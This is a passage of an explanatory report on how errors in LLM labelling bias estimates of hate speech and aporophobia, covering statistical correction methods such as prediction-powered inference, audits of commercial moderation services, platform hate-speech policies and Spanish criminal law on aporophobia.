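The estimated change is the real change multiplied by the factor in brackets. For Zephyr the factor is 1 − 0.316 − 0.239, or about 0.45. If the share of hateful tweets fell from 43% to 33%, Zephyr's estimate would fall only from 43.0% to 38.6%, and a researcher would need about five times as many tweets to distinguish the smaller change from chance. For Mistral the factor is 0.35, so its estimate would understate the change even more.

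Error rates that differ between groups can create false differences, whereas shrinkage only makes real ones harder to find. Suppose 10% of posts in each of two cities oppose a shelter, and a model misses 30% of those posts in both. In Ashford it wrongly flags 5% of the other posts. In Brent, where people ask more questions about housing, it wrongly flags 15%. The estimates are then 11.5% for Ashford and 20.5% for Brent, a 9-point gap between cities with the same level of opposition. Even if opposition in Ashford were really 15%, its estimate would be only 14.8%, and Brent would still appear to have more opposition. Labelling more posts would not remove the false gap and would make it look more certain.

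Curto and colleagues' comparison of countries in *The Crime of Being Poor* could have this problem. Suppose that 2% of both the American and the Indian sentences really linked poverty with crime, and that the model missed a sixth of those. A false alarm rate of about 8% for American sentences and 1% for Indian ones would produce the whole gap between the published rates of 9.1% and 2.6%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the test sample is too small to rule it out.

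A model with 95% accuracy can still bias an estimate if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) claims that this bias can be arbitrarily large, but that isn't true of simple percentages. If 5% of labels are wrong, a percentage can be off by at most 5 points, and the gap between two equally large groups by at most 10. Even so, if a label applies to only 3% of posts, 5 extra points would nearly triple the estimate.

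### Three small models and four prompts

Kotte's tweets came from TweetEval, a public benchmark. Besides hate speech, the models labelled offensive language, sentiment, emotion, irony and the writer's position on abortion. All three models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters each (the numbers adjusted during training).

Kotte wrote four prompts for each task. The neutral one gave only the task, and another also told the model that it was deeply committed to safety and fairness. A "depersonalised" prompt told the model that it was a text-classification function, and the last let it reason briefly before answering.

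| Estimated share of tweets | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful (reference: 43.0%)** | | | |
| Neutral prompt | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Safety prompt | 40.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Depersonalised prompt | 36.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Reasoning first | 47.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| **Against abortion (reference: 67.5%)** | | | |
| Neutral prompt | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety prompt | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
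| Depersonalised prompt | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Reasoning first | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

With the neutral prompt, the models underestimated opposition to abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points, mostly because they labelled too many tweets as taking no position. No prompt fixed this, and the safety prompt made it worse for two of the three models. Mistral's estimate ranged from 37% to 54% depending on the prompt, so two researchers using the same model on the same tweets could disagree about whether most of the tweets opposed abortion.

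Prompting Zephyr to reason before labelling made its estimate of hate speech prevalence less accurate (47.0% instead of 43.0%) but its labels more accurate. The false benign rate fell from 31.6% to 20.2%, and the published figures imply that the false alarm rate also fell slightly, to about 22%. Choosing the prompt with the more accurate prevalence estimate would therefore have meant choosing the one with more labelling errors.

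Kotte describes Zephyr as lenient, meaning that it tends not to use harmful labels, and Mistral and Qwen as overcorrecting. The contrast is clear for hate speech, but for offensive language all three models missed a larger share of the offensive tweets than they wrongly flagged of the harmless ones. Zephyr missed 72.9% and wrongly flagged 3.1%, Mistral missed 31.2% and wrongly flagged 16.5%, and Qwen missed 26.3% and wrongly flagged 18.1%. A model's leaning on one label is therefore a poor guide to its leaning on another.

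Average scores don't reveal these differences either. Qwen had the best macro-F1 across the six tasks, 0.70 compared with 0.66 for Zephyr, but it overestimated hate speech by 28 points.

The study compares three models that differ in their pretraining text, later training and developer, so it can't show that safety training caused the errors. The prompts also named the labels without defining them, so some of Mistral's false positives may come from applying a broader definition of hate speech than the human coders used. The abortion result is based on 280 tweets on one topic, but a shortfall of 24 points is much too large to be due to chance.

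### How often the conclusions change

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They first reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested LLM annotation in social science or gave advice about it. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 did not discuss how to validate the model. The team counted only four papers that mentioned that model labels could lead to false findings in later statistical analysis.

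They then collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 existing datasets, including three tasks on hate speech but none on poverty. They wrote 2,361 hypotheses for these tasks, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the United Kingdom contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

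The researchers tested each hypothesis once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They followed the usual standard and called a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A model's labels led to a wrong conclusion if they changed whether the difference was significant or reversed its direction.

| Model | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | False positive | Missed difference | Reversed difference |
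|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| *Random labels* | *52.6%* | *8.0%* | *93.0%* | *4.3%* |

When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels produced one 26.3% of the time. When the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed or reversed it 36.0% of the time. The overall risk is the average of these two error rates, about 31%, though a list of recommendations in the same paper gives 27% for the best models. The size of a difference was even less reliable. GPT-4o's estimate was within 10% of the human one for only 2.7% of the differences it correctly identified.

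Some of these wrong conclusions are trivial. When a result is close to the significance threshold with human labels, changing a few labels can move it across, and false positives reached nearly 70% for results that had just missed significance. But errors were also common far from the threshold. Even a model that labelled accurately, with an F1 of 0.93, led to the wrong conclusion half the time on one task. Agreement among the human annotators didn't predict the risk of a wrong conclusion.

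Baumann and colleagues also analysed what predicts a wrong conclusion. Their analysis explained only 15% of the variance, and the prompt's level of detail and the presence of examples together accounted for about 0.1% of that 15%. Prompts can still matter, because the analysis held F1 constant and so left out any benefit from prompts that improve the labels. It also looked only at broad types of prompt, while Kotte's results show that the wording can move an estimate by 17 points.

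By choosing among the models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could also have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and reversed 68.3% of the real differences. These rates are high partly because there were about a hundred combinations to choose from. A hundred independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The best defence is to commit to a model and prompt in advance, or to report the result for every combination.

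The newest models in the study were the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, both from 2025, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. It is hard to guess how many fewer, because increasing model size was already helping less. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters reduced Llama's risk by 14 points, and going from 8 billion to 70 billion reduced it by 5. The researchers also removed texts that human annotators disagreed on. Annotators often disagree about posts on homelessness, so the risk for them could be higher.

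### Correcting an estimate with human labels

A small random sample of human labels can correct an estimate made from many model labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) measures the model's average error on the sample and subtracts it from the estimate for the full collection.

Suppose a model labels 15% of 20,000 posts as hostile to homeless people. A researcher draws another 400 posts at random, and both the model and a careful human coder label them.

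| Invented data: 400 posts | Human: hostile | Human: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Model: hostile | 24 | 32 |
| Model: harmless | 8 | 336 |

In this sample the model labels 56 posts hostile (14%) and the human labels 32 (8%), so the model's figure is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 from 15 gives a corrected estimate of 9%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors ÷ 400 + variance of the model's labels ÷ 20,000)

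which is 1.96 × √(0.0964 ÷ 400 + 0.1275 ÷ 20,000), or 3.1 points.

Using only the 400 human labels would give an estimate of 8%, with a smaller margin of error of 2.7 points. The correction widened the margin because the model was wrong on 10% of the posts, while only 8% were hostile. When a label is rare, using a mediocre model can make the estimate less precise.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight to give the model, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (the original method). The best weight in this example is about 0.4. The estimate is then the human figure of 8% plus 0.4 times the difference between the model's rates in the full collection (15%) and in the sample (14%), which comes to 8.4%.

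| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 15.0% | 14.5% to 15.5% |
| Human labels only | 8.0% | 5.3% to 10.7% |
| Correction with weight 1 | 9.0% | 5.9% to 12.1% |
| Correction with weight 0.4 | 8.4% | 6.1% to 10.7% |

The model's labels alone give by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is wrong. The weighted correction is as precise as about 540 human labels without the model, so the coder has to label roughly 140 fewer posts.

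*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the model's labels must be independent of the data used in the analysis. A researcher who revises a prompt until it works well on the 400 posts and then uses the same posts for the correction will underestimate the model's errors on the other 20,000. Fang and colleagues' advice to keep a separate sample for the final score applies here too.

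#### Comparing groups

Subtracting the same 6 points everywhere would leave the false gap between Ashford and Brent untouched. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, offer a method for comparisons, which they call design-based supervised learning. They train a small statistical model on the human-labelled posts to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other facts, such as the city. Each post that no human has read gets this prediction as its value. Each post that a human has labelled gets

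prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection for human labelling

Suppose each post has a 2% chance of being selected for human labelling. If the LLM predicts 0.3 for a selected post and the human labels it hostile (1), its value becomes 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 0.02, or 35.3. The value is so large because the post represents 50 posts, nearly all of which nobody checked. It is meaningless as a score for a single post, but averaging the values across all of a city's posts gives an unbiased estimate for that city, even if the LLM makes different errors in each city.

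The method works only if every post has a nonzero chance of selection that the researcher knows. It would not work if coders picked the posts that looked interesting.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets with 100 human labels each. The LLM was Flan-UL2, an older Google model.

| Typical error, in percentage points | LLM's accuracy | LLM labels only | Human labels only | Corrected |
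|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech, six categories | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The correction removed nearly all of the bias. But when the LLM's labels were poor, the result was hardly better than using the 100 human labels alone.

#### Choosing which posts people read

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) presents confidence-driven inference, which reduces the human work by having people label more of the texts that the LLM probably got wrong. The LLM labels each text and gives a probability that the label is right, and a program learns how these probabilities relate to actual mistakes. Texts with a greater chance of being selected for human labelling count for less in the estimate, which corrects for the uneven selection. As in *PPI++*,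 a weight limits the influence of poor model labels.

Researchers estimated five quantities from texts about politeness, global warming and political bias, using human labels to correct for errors in GPT-4o's labels. This method needed at least 25% fewer human labels than using human labels alone. When they used GPT-4o's labels without correction, the 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 90% of the time, contained it 0%, 2%, 52%, 69% and 90% of the time for the five quantities.

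GPT-4o agreed best with people when labelling whether headlines treated global warming as a serious concern, with a kappa of 0.57, but this task also produced the worst result. Headlines containing words such as "expert" or "proven" were less likely than others to treat global warming as a serious concern, and GPT-4o's labels reversed this difference. Agreement at that level therefore does not guarantee that a study will get even the direction of a difference right, and the coders who labelled tweets for aporophobia had the same kappa with one another.

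#### The price of correction

Baumann and colleagues tested two correction methods, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, on their hypotheses. Mixing human and model labels without correction produced false positives 30% to 38% of the time. Confidence-driven inference reduced that rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, the corrections increased the share of real differences that went undetected, by up to 60 percentage points.

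In the invented example, with 10,000 model labels in each of two cities, the gap between the cities has a margin of error of about 1 point. That margin doesn't account for the model's labelling errors, so almost any gap looks significant, whether it is real or comes from those errors. A correction based on 200 human labels per city widens the margin to about 4.5 points. Most false gaps then no longer look significant, but neither do most real gaps of 4 points or less.

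In these tests, 1,000 human labels alone had an overall risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used a model. This is hard to reconcile with the savings that Gligorić and colleagues found, since the weight should prevent a model's labels from making the results worse. One possible explanation is that this guarantee holds only for large samples. Another is that the savings are small for many tasks and disappear in an average over 37 of them. In either case, a project that can obtain 1,000 human labels would do well to calculate the result from those first and use the model's labels only if they make the interval narrower.

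### Newer methods

Fang and colleagues' guide covers free software for these corrections, including the packages dsl, ipd and ppi_py. Statisticians have continued to improve the methods in 2026.

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked language models for the probability of each category instead of a single label. A post that the model rates 55% likely to be hateful counts as 0.55, while a blatant threat might count as 0.99. They tested three models on news sentences, protest reports and online comments labelled for hate speech. Using probabilities made the corrected estimates more accurate in every case, by 3% to 21% with the prediction-powered method and by 1% to 4% with design-based supervised learning.

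The hate speech task was to estimate differences between platforms with human labels for 300 comments. Estimates from those labels alone had a typical error of 5.23 percentage points.

| Typical error, in percentage points | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels, uncorrected | 4.86 | 5.51 | 3.26 |
| Probabilities, uncorrected | 4.62 | 5.16 | 3.84 |
| Single labels, prediction-powered | 5.99 | 5.67 | 6.25 |
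| Probabilities, prediction-powered | 5.78 | 4.84 | 5.62 |
| Single labels, design-based | 4.86 | 4.81 | 4.81 |
| Probabilities, design-based | 4.81 | 4.66 | 4.78 |

On the hate speech task, Qwen's uncorrected labels gave the smallest error, and correcting them made the results about 1.5 points less accurate. This is the best argument against always correcting, because when a model's bias is small, a correction based on 300 comments adds more noise than it removes. But a researcher can't know beforehand that the bias is small, and correction protects against the possibility that it is large. On the news sentences, the design-based correction reduced the error of Qwen's single labels from 12.27 points to 11.51.

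All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, address the common case where two coders label a sample and an expert reviews part of it. They correct the coders' labels using the expert's decisions, then use the corrected labels to correct the model's. In simulations, some based on real Wikipedia comments, this reduced the error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the posts the expert had reviewed. The expert has to review some posts on which the coders agree, because both coders may make the same mistake. This safeguard is important for posts about poverty, but it can't correct a prejudice the expert shares with the coders.

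*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect measurements instead of relying on trusted human labels. This would be useful where expert labels are expensive. But models trained on similar text may link homelessness with crime in the same way, and researchers could then mistake their agreement for accuracy.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) measures how stable labels are across prompts with the same meaning and recommends taking the majority label. This recommendation has a similar limit. A majority vote reduces the effect of any one wording, but it would not have corrected the abortion estimates in Kotte's study, because all three models gave estimates that were far too low with all four prompts.

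### Model output as training data

The correction methods fix totals but don't change individual labels, so they don't help someone whose harmless post a model has flagged, or a researcher who uses the labels to train another model. Researchers often train a small classifier this way because it is much cheaper to run on millions of posts. The homelessness studies by Ranjit and colleagues and by Karr and colleagues both did so. If the original model flags sympathetic posts that mention encampments, the new one may learn to do the same.

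Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related problem in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They had Llama 3.1 8B write texts biased about gender or culture, mixed these with real data, and trained the same model further on the mixture. The biased texts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the training data.

After this training, the model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It also became worse at tasks directly related to bias, such as detecting misogyny and homophobia. Even a small share of biased text did damage, and larger shares did more. When 10% or 20% of the data was biased, however, average performance generally improved on tasks the researchers considered less directly related to bias, including hate speech detection. Overall accuracy can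 therefore rise while a model gets worse at recognising contempt for particular groups.

In another experiment they repeated the cycle several times, each time mixing real data with an equal amount of text from the model. The bias grew with each round, and eventually accuracy fell for men as well as women.

GPT-4o mini shifted in the opposite direction. After training on biased biographies, it recommended women for jobs more often and suggested higher salaries for them. Li and colleagues suspect that its earlier safety training had made it sensitive to gender bias, so the biased examples strengthened its tendency to compensate. If so, a classifier trained on prejudiced labels could err in either direction, depending on the model it is built on.

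These results come from texts that a model wrote, mostly under instructions to include bias. In annotation, the model only labels texts that people wrote. Its labels are probably less biased than these texts, so the effects may be smaller. The study also left out socioeconomic bias. To test for it, researchers could train one copy of a classifier on human labels for posts about homelessness and another on a model's labels for the same posts, then compare their false alarm rates on posts by homeless people.

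Li and colleagues tried three remedies: adding a warning to the biased texts, masking the words that name a group, and changing the training procedure to make the model's internal representations of generated and real texts more alike. Each helped with only some tasks and kinds of bias. Masking worked best when the biased share was only 5% and the bias was explicit. Masking would be a poor fit for posts about poverty, because a classifier often can't recognise contempt for homeless people without seeing the word "homeless".

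## Observed use in content moderation and public services

Large platforms now use LLMs to help decide which posts break their rules. Outsiders can see little of how these models label posts about poor people. The biggest platforms' hate speech rules don't cover poverty or homelessness, so a model could apply them correctly and still leave contempt for poor people online.

### Meta and TikTok

In May 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that LLMs were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", according to the American radio station WYSU (2025). Meta was also using LLMs to take posts out of the human review queue when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules. This frees reviewers for harder cases, but a hostile post that the model wrongly clears may never reach a person.

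In March 2026, Meta announced that it would soon rely less on outside companies for human moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). It promised that people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators in favor of more AI* quotes two examples, appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, both of which are much rarer than decisions about single posts. By June, LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

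TikTok has been more cautious, at least in public. The company writes in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed in April, that it is "starting to use" LLMs in moderation. Its automated systems check every post before it appears. They remove a post on their own only when there is high confidence that it breaks a rule, mainly in clear-cut areas such as nudity. TikTok says hate speech is one area where human moderators concentrate, because it depends on context.

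| Case | Status |
|---|---|
| Meta: LLMs clear some posts without human review (2025) | Documented use |
| Meta: LLMs replace half of human review requests (June 2026) | Documented use, according to press reports |
| Meta: LLMs handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content (end of 2026) | Planned use |
| TikTok: LLMs assist moderation (April 2026) | Documented use, extent unknown |
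| South Bend: dashboards of posts about homelessness | Planned use |
| Harm to poor people from an LLM's labels in any of these cases | No evidence found |

The OECD keeps a public record of AI incidents. Its entry *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) classifies the change as a hazard rather than an incident because the news reports described a credible risk but no actual harm.

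Moderation failures have harmed other groups. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's systems failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Both cases show that the posts a system misses can have serious consequences, though neither is evidence about LLM annotation.

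### Which platforms protect poor people

Platforms usually define hate speech as an attack on people because of a protected characteristic, and then list the characteristics. Meta, YouTube and X all list caste, but none lists class, poverty or housing status.

| Platform | Are class, poverty or housing status on the list? |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram and Threads | No |
| YouTube | No |
| X | No |
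| TikTok, users' posts (late 2023) | No |
| TikTok, advertisements | Yes: socio-economic background |
| Snapchat | Unclear: its pages disagree |
| Discord | Yes: housing status, socioeconomic status and source of income |

Meta's *Hateful conduct* bans insults such as allegations of dirtiness, worthlessness, basic criminality and mental illness. These closely match the themes that Curto and colleagues found in tweets about poor people. The policy also bans calls to deny a protected group access to spaces or social services, and some opponents of shelters want to deny homeless people such access. The rules therefore cover much of the content of aporophobic posts but do not cover the people those posts target.

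A post calling homeless people filthy doesn't break Meta's hateful conduct rule, but one calling homeless Mexicans filthy could, because national origin is on the rule's list of protected traits. Meta also gives some protection to unlisted traits, such as occupation, when a post mentions them along with a listed one. Homeless people who belong to a protected group may therefore have more protection than those who don't.

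Meta's separate policy on violence and incitement still applies to posts about homeless people, and X still prohibits harassing an individual, homeless or not. These rules do not cover general statements of contempt, such as the claim that all homeless people are thieves.

YouTube's *Hate speech policy* adds veterans and the victims of major violent events to the usual groups, so a platform can protect people for reasons other than an inherited trait. TikTok listed 13 protected attributes in its filing for late 2023, including tribe and immigration status. Under its guidelines released in April 2024, it may consider other attributes when it has more context, for example from a local charity (TikTok, 2024). The current list may differ from the 2023 one. TikTok's rules for advertisers are broader, and its *Discrimination, Harassment, and Bullying* bans advertisements that attack people for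 their socio-economic background.

Snapchat's rules on socio-economic status have become harder to follow. Snap's *Hateful Content, Terrorism, and Violent Extremism* (2024) listed it as a protected characteristic, but a version of that page online in May 2026 did not. Another page on the company's site, *Hate, Terrorism and Extremism*, still named it in February. Discord's *Hateful Conduct Policy Explainer* has the broadest list of protected characteristics. It includes "source of income", which would presumably cover people who live on benefits.

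These lists affect which of a model's labels count as errors. If a moderation model at Meta labels "homeless people are thieves" acceptable, it has applied the hateful conduct rule correctly, even though the post would count as Direct aporophobia under the DRAX guidelines. Researchers could also use Meta's and Discord's policies as the two definitions in a test of whether a model misses contempt for homeless people because of the definition or because of prejudice.

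### Spanish criminal law

Spain, where Cortina coined the word, added aporophobia to its criminal code in two steps.

The first was a child protection law, published in the official gazette on June 5, 2021 (BOE, 2021). It made aporophobia an aggravating circumstance, so a judge can treat an assault as more serious if the attacker acted out of contempt for the poor, even if the victim was not poor. The law also added aporophobia to the grounds for the crime of serious discrimination at work. An employer who discriminates and does not correct this after an official demand or penalty can face six months to two years in prison, or a fine.

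The 2021 law left Article 510, which covers hate speech, unchanged because the Senate removed a planned amendment, as recorded in the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica de protección integral a la infancia*. *Ley Orgánica 6/2022, de 12 de julio* (BOE, 2022) added aporophobia to the article a year later. Publicly inciting hatred, hostility, discrimination or violence against people out of aporophobia now carries one to four years in prison and a fine. Seriously humiliating people for the same reason carries six months to two years in prison and a fine.

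A post can therefore be a crime in Spain without breaking Meta's hateful conduct rule. Users in the European Union can ask Meta to remove posts that they believe violate their country's hate speech laws, so someone in Spain could report such a post as illegal. But someone has to see the post and report it first, whereas Meta itself looks for attacks on protected groups. A model that labels posts under Meta's worldwide rule would not flag such a post.

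The law is also a poor basis for labelling posts, because it punishes incitement and humiliation, while the DRAX guidelines cover any negative generalisation about poor people. Many posts that express aporophobia would not be crimes, and a court would need more context than a single post to decide whether it was one.

### Audits of commercial moderation services

Outsiders can't send test posts through Meta's internal models, but they can test the moderation services that companies sell to websites. In the largest such audit, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and to Perspective between March and August 2024.

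The texts came from four public collections with human labels. The table gives results for two of them: Civil Comments, which contains long comments with explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which contains real posts that imply stereotypes.

| Service | False alarm rate, Civil Comments | False benign rate, Civil Comments | False alarm rate, SBIC | False benign rate, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
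| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

All five services missed more of the implied hate than of the explicit hate, and OpenAI's service and Perspective missed more than half of the implied hate. Contempt for the poor is often implied, as in a joke about someone's clothes, so the services may also miss many hateful posts about poverty. This is only indirect evidence, because none of the eight groups that Hartmann and colleagues compared is defined by poverty or housing. The experiment by Fasching and Lelkes is still the closest evidence on class bias in commercial services.

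OpenAI's published false benign rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written implicit hate, looks wrong. Half the texts are hateful and the false alarm rate is 5.6%, so the reported accuracy of 70.3% implies a false benign rate of about 54%. At that rate, OpenAI's service would look less impressive on implicit hate, and its result would be closer to its result on SBIC.

Some errors come from the choice of cut-off rather than from the model's scores. On ToxiGen, Perspective gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one 83% of the time, but it missed 75% of the hateful texts because they scored below the cut-off. A website could catch more of them by lowering the cut-off, but it would also flag more harmless texts. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that the companies give customers better advice on choosing a cut-off.

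#### Why the services made mistakes

In a second experiment, the researchers swapped group names and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. They used 34 pairs of terms, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one, in 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Most marginalised groups got higher hate scores than the dominant group in the same harmless sentence. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than terms for White people.

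Amazon's service had the lowest combined error rates on both collections in the table, but it showed the strongest bias in the swap test, against terms for Muslims and Jews. A customer who chose a supplier by accuracy alone would not have noticed this bias. Adding "homeless people" and "people on benefits" to the 34 pairs would extend the audit to poverty with little extra work.

The researchers then estimated how much each word had contributed to wrong labels. Group names such as "gay" and "jews" made harmless texts more likely to be labelled as hate, while cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" made hateful texts more likely to be missed. A post that politely wishes homeless people good health but wants them far from the writer's street might avoid a hate label for the same reason.

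Two of the researchers also coded a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses by hand. Counter-speech, which answers or rejects hate, made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms. Harmless sentences that did little more than name a group made up 6% to 27%. The coders thought that 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not. Mistakes in the reference labels therefore account for a meaningful but small share of the services' apparent errors.

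It is unclear how much of this applies to LLMs. Most of the companies did not disclose what type of model they used, and Perspective relied on models based on BERT, which is much older than current LLMs. Any of these systems may have changed since 2024.

#### Newer open models

The paper by Sabadin and colleagues includes more recent models, but they are open models, not commercial services. Three of the five systems, including the two in the table, were guardrail models. The researchers gave them implicit hate and harmless text that resembles it, such as counter-speech, in eleven languages.

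| Model | Language | Harmless texts flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| PolyGuard | Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| PolyGuard | Hindi in Latin script | 56.7% | 40.0% |

In English, both models missed far less implicit hate than the commercial services had, although the tests used different texts. PolyGuard did so by flagging most of the harmless texts too. Larger models were much better than a small one at distinguishing hate from similar but harmless texts in nine of the languages, but hardly better in Arabic and romanised Hindi. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than individual native speakers.

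Developers designed the guardrail models to check requests to a chatbot, not to moderate posts, so it would be unfair to judge the models strictly on these results. The results also can't support conclusions about poverty, because Sabadin and colleagues left out abuse of groups that their test collections don't treat as protected. They did so because those collections label such abuse non-hateful.

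Their advice on sample sizes is useful for any future audit that includes poor people. Suppose a service has the same 10% error rate for ten groups, and an auditor tests 100 texts per group. Chance alone will produce an average gap of 9.2 points between the best-served and worst-served groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting one group with an error rate 10 points higher than the others, an auditor needs about 200 texts per group. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. An audit of both false alarms and misses needs that many harmless texts and that many hateful texts for each group.

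### What outsiders can't see

An audit of a commercial service shows how the service labels test texts, but not what happens to real users. That also depends on the website using the service, which may delete a flagged post, hide it from recommendations or send it to a human reviewer. Two websites can treat the same score differently.

Mistaken removals are especially hard to study. More than 96% of the content that TikTok's automated systems removed in 2024 was taken down before anyone had viewed it. Early removal keeps harmful content from being seen, but if the post was a homeless person's account of a night outside, only the writer and TikTok would know that it had existed. TikTok tells users when it removes their posts and lets them appeal, but appeals alone would give a biased sample because some people are less likely than others to appeal.

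Public reporting has also become less detailed. TikTok's filing for late 2023 defined hate speech and listed the protected attributes. The 2026 filing omits disclosures about categories of content because federal courts found those parts of the California law unconstitutional. It also contains no error rates for the company's LLMs and no breakdown by the group a post is about.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, sees benefits in the new models, including better moderation in languages with little training data. But it warns in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and it asks for more published assessments and independent oversight. For posts about poverty, a useful assessment would need the exact instructions the model received and a random sample that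 includes posts the model left up. Meta could also hide the writers' identities and let outside researchers relabel the sample. Such a test might support Meta's claim that LLMs outperform people, but nobody outside the company can check that claim now.

### Letters, complaints and case notes

A benefits office or a city complaints line that sorted its messages with an LLM would use it to decide which to read first, not to detect hate. The worst error would therefore be to label an urgent message as routine.

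Suppose an office receives 10,000 letters, of which 200 are urgent, for example because the writer is about to lose their home. Of the urgent letters, 150 are written in standard English and 50 are written in a dialect or by someone still learning English. A model misses 15 of the 150 and 20 of the 50, and wrongly marks 100 other letters as urgent. Its accuracy is 98.7%, but it misses 10% of the urgent letters in standard English and 40% of the other urgent letters.

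Staff would struggle to find this with a random check, because only one letter in 200 is both urgent and in non-standard English. Matched pairs would work better here too. Staff could take letters that turned out to be urgent, rewrite them in several styles, and compare the labels.

The people affected would also find a mistake harder to notice than TikTok users do. TikTok notifies users when it removes a video and lets them appeal, but someone whose letter waits three weeks may assume that everyone waits that long. An office could reduce the harm by using the model only to move letters up the queue and by having staff read the rest within a fixed time.

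Before citing a particular system as evidence about LLMs, a researcher should check whether it uses one. Like an LLM, a program that searches letters for words such as "eviction" can miss urgent ones, but it hasn't learned to associate poverty with crime. The researcher would then need to know whether staff read every letter anyway, and whether the office has compared error rates for different groups of letter writers.
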